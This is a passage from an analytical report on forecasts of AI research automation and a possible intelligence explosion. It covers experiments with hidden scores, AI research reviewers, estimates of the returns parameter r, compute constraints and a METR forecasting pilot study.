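Jaffe and Sherburn tested this directly by making four of their problems messier. They told the models that a score existed but hid how it worked and the data the models would normally have used to check their progress. On these four problems, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the efficiency of the best experts to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, because they could still see their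 scores.

Hiding the score roughly halved the models' efficiency, which seems to support Greenblatt, but the effect on forecast dates could be small. Both models lost a similar proportion, so the result is no evidence that AI improves more slowly on messy problems. If efficiency doubles every three months and messiness always halves it, AI reaches any given level on messy problems only three months later than on tidy ones.

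The models' response to the missing score is also some evidence for early forecasts. In nearly every run, they built their own tests to replace it. Researchers at AI companies have to do much the same, because they rarely have a perfect measure of what they want from a model. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from the training data, and these often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain.

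Hiding the scores makes a problem only mildly messy, however, because somebody had still chosen the problem and made sure that it had a solution worth finding. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their ordinary problems an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But they acknowledge that their problems lack some of the factors that matter most in frontier research. No problem needed more than one chip, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes.

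On the open questions in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents settled for weak results and stopped with money left to spend, so doubling their budget would probably not have helped. A forecaster can allow for slower work by adding a few months to a date, but an agent that gets stuck may need a new ability, and trends in efficiency don't show when it will acquire one. The same problem made Cotra doubt whether AI research had reached adequacy.

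If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to reward it in training, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. The reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, often for the right reasons, but because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad or were just too strict. It is also unclear how accurate such a reviewer could be. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals that experienced AI safety researchers had compared. Even after choosing cases where people tended to agree, the company estimated that another researcher would agree with the test's labels only 77% of the time. Proof checkers give consistent verdicts, but a model trained to satisfy research reviewers would learn their mistakes as well as their good judgement.

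In one case, AI has already done a large part of what Clark's event requires. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a vast amount of text, when developers train it to be useful. According to The Decoder, Sol did this autonomously from a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues say only that Sol helped, saving researchers several weeks, and note that its 81-page system card does not mention the work.

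Luna is close to the below-frontier result Clark expected to see first, but it is not a successor in his sense, because it is smaller than Sol and Sol did not build it from scratch. It favours the weaker reading of his forecast, which a single successful training run would satisfy. Such a run would mostly involve engineering and improving scores on metrics people have already defined, and AI is now good at both.

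The stronger reading depends more on what share of frontier research consists of open questions like the two the agents failed on. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know that share. If Clark is right that most progress takes little originality, an AI company could make a lot of progress without the skill those agents lacked.

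## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion after automation

Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor. He has given no probability for an intelligence explosion, although Axios reported his forecast under the headline "Intelligence explosion". He told Axios that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but did not say by how much or how sure he was.

In September, Clark co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an explosion as the compression of years of progress into months or less. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one, but they don't say how likely it is.

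### Faster research against harder ideas

AI systems that do research can improve AI software, including algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again. A company can use new software almost at once, while new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Most forecasts therefore concern an explosion driven by software alone.

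Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

The main obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy improvement that can be made only once. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, progress slows again.

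Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this contest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With fixed computing power, growth accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares this acceleration with human history. Twice as many people could do twice as much farming, and they also thought of better ways to farm, so output more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner.

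The condition follows from a short calculation. Let Q be all the research effort so far and S the efficiency of the software. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Q^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the effort it adds each month is proportional to S, so

dQ/dt ∝ Q^r,

and the time it takes to double Q is proportional to Q^(1 − r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

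| r | Growth of the AI workforce per doubling of research effort | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 15% longer |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 13% shorter |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times | 46% shorter |

This simple version ignores duplicated work and every limit except the difficulty of finding new ideas. On similar assumptions, Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about 1.5 years.

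An r slightly above 1 would be much less dramatic. At 1.07, each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the last, so years could pass before anyone noticed the acceleration. Even an r below 1 doesn't rule out a large jump at the start. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), describe full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, which could produce a burst of progress even if growth then faded. They expect a significant additional acceleration, more than sceptics predict but less than a runaway explosion.

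### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. In Tadepalli's central case, software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so

r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

He compares this with earlier estimates, including several by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

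| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

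Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame experts' disagreement on flawed data and models. The growth of software efficiency is especially uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for the early training of small models to tenfold a year for all software. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the lower rate would put r at about 0.5 and the higher rate at about 2.7.

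Tadepalli's model adds the condition that AI must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will hold back progress. The usual calculation instead treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking over new tasks. In his central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which is comfortably fast enough. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

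Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence, which is poor. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. Better measurements of efficiency growth could therefore move the result most of the way towards 0% or 100%.

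Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research has already reached the point where acceleration would sustain itself. They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with a model about 16 points above the one they had in February 2025. Spread evenly over those points, the gain is

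4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain is probably even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each point has been growing. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because AI can speed up research without the acceleration being self-reinforcing.

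Even an r above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code for running calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. AI could find such improvements quickly and then run out, so progress would speed up only briefly.

### Computing power as a limit

Automating research also wouldn't supply the chips needed to run experiments. Wiblin argues that if Anthropic automated its whole staff, computing power would limit its progress even more than it does now. The company's research team has already grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical speed-up. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year during a PhD ten years ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet the field as a whole had kept moving at roughly the same pace.

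Experiments use most of the computing power that companies spend on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of it for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

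Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the company can test twice as many models of that quality on the same chips. Forethought notes that past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of much larger ones, and AI may get better at this. On TasteVal, the best model used less than half as much chip time as the best experts, which is some evidence that good judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

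The reply depends on small experiments being a good guide to large ones. Some evidence suggests that they often aren't. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms make no difference until the company gets more chips.

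The shortage of chips is a strong reason to doubt that progress could keep accelerating for long on a fixed supply, but a weaker reason to doubt a shorter speed-up, partly because companies would still be buying chips during it. Tadepalli's 49% leaves out limits on experiments and training, so including them would lower it.

### The pilot study of a threefold speed-up

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study in which they asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters directly about the odds of a large speed-up. The experts were chosen for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

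METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The event being forecast was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

To triple the overall pace of progress, software would probably have to speed up by more than a factor of three, because both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from computing power and half from software. If computing power keeps growing at its usual pace, software must advance five times as fast as before, since (1 + 5) / 2 = 3.

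| What participants had to assume | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' odds more than doubled when they assumed that AI could do the research projects, while the experts' median barely changed. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would become that capable, rather than about what would follow. The experts' result is odd, because success on such projects should make a speed-up more likely. They may already have expected AI to succeed, or the sample may have been too small.

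The two groups' forecasts diverged again when they were asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The panel's agreement is a closer match for the stronger reading of Clark's event than success on month-long projects, so the experts' view fits his concern about what comes next.

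The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. The experts generally thought that a threefold speed-up implied AGI, which would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

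The study had only 18 participants, so a few people could have moved the medians a lot. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. The study also predates the advances of 2026, so the 20% and 8% are out of date as overall odds. The conditional forecasts should be less out of date, because they already assume much more capable AI.

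### How long the next steps might take

Other forecasters have estimated how much time would pass between milestones, or how fast research would be after automation.

| Forecaster | Starting point | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, if it comes before 2035 | TED-AI after about 1.75 years |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Supremacy within a year |
| Kwa | Research output in early 2026 | 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 |
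| Wiblin | Full automation | Progress perhaps 2, 10 or 20 times as fast |

If parity came in December 2028, at the end of Clark's period, the median wait in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post would put TED-AI in autumn 2030. It could come somewhat sooner, because Greenblatt expects a shorter wait if parity arrives early.

Cotra expects the wait to be less than a year because parity would, in effect, increase the number of AI researchers from thousands to millions. On Planned Obsolescence, she adds that the resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from far less data. The objection about computing power applies to her forecast, since all those researchers would have to share the available chips.

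The two intervals can both be right, because TED-AI must also excel outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at optimising algorithms but not at tasks where good data are scarce. In that case, AI could reach supremacy in AI research on Cotra's schedule while TED-AI was still years away.

Training time sets another limit. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and at three months each a company could train at most four successive generations a year. It might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. When the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its forecasting model in August 2026, the predicted progress after automation became somewhat slower and the fastest scenarios became less likely.

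Halstead then required at least six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might have missed. He also capped the wait in most simulations, because AI could speed up chip design and production as well. Lifland shortened his forecast of the wait for much the same reason. The group's later odds of TED-AI before 2028 suggest that they still expect the whole process to be quick.

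Kwa's figures look like the most dramatic, but they don't require an explosion. The summary of his note on METR's website says that AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035 in most simulations, though a later passage puts the upper end at 100 million. Nine years of the fivefold annual growth that he assumes for early 2026 would give

5^9 ≈ 2 million.

The range in the summary equals average growth of 2.2-fold to sixfold a year, so many of the simulations show slower growth than the present trend. Automation mostly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa says his model is meant to estimate when automation will happen, not to forecast what happens afterwards, when superhuman research taste could speed up progress.

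Wiblin's range is wide because he doesn't know how much the supply of chips would matter. If chips are the main limit, replacing every researcher with AI might only double the pace of progress. A tenfold or twentyfold increase would probably require AI with exceptional research insight that could quickly find much more efficient algorithms.

### Combining Clark's odds with a conditional forecast

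Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's 60% next to the pilot study's 8% and 20% as evidence for acceleration. The study's participants were forecasting a threefold speed-up, while Clark was forecasting that AI would build its own successor, so the figures don't show that he is several times as confident as they are.

A reader might instead try to get the odds of an explosion by multiplying Clark's 60% by the experts' conditional 20.5%:

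60% × 20.5% ≈ 12%.

The rule behind this calculation is

P(successor and speed-up) = P(successor) × P(speed-up, given a successor).

The 20.5% is the chance of a speed-up if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects by 2027. An AI could do that and still be unable to train a frontier model, so the 60% is the probability of a different event and can't be multiplied by the 20.5%.

The dates don't match either. Clark's event can happen as late as December 2028, but the pilot study's two-year period must end before 2029 and contain six years' worth of growth. If 2027 were an ordinary year, 2028 would need five years' worth. A model that built its first successor in December 2028 would fulfil Clark's forecast too late to contribute to that growth. Using his May odds for the end of 2027 brings the dates closer and halves the product to about 6%, but the events are still different.

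A valid calculation would need the chance of a threefold speed-up by some later date, such as the end of 2030, given that Clark's event had happened by the end of 2028. If a forecaster put that chance at 50%, the chance of both would be 60% × 50% = 30%. The total chance of a speed-up by the end of 2030 would be higher, because it could also follow a successor built in 2029. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of a speed-up in the 40% of cases where Clark's event had not happened by the end of 2028, the total would be 30% + (40% × 10%) = 34%.

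The conditional probability also depends on how the forecaster interprets Clark's event. A slow and costly first successor would be weak evidence that a speed-up was near. Research at full pace without people would be much stronger evidence, but it is less likely by the end of 2028.
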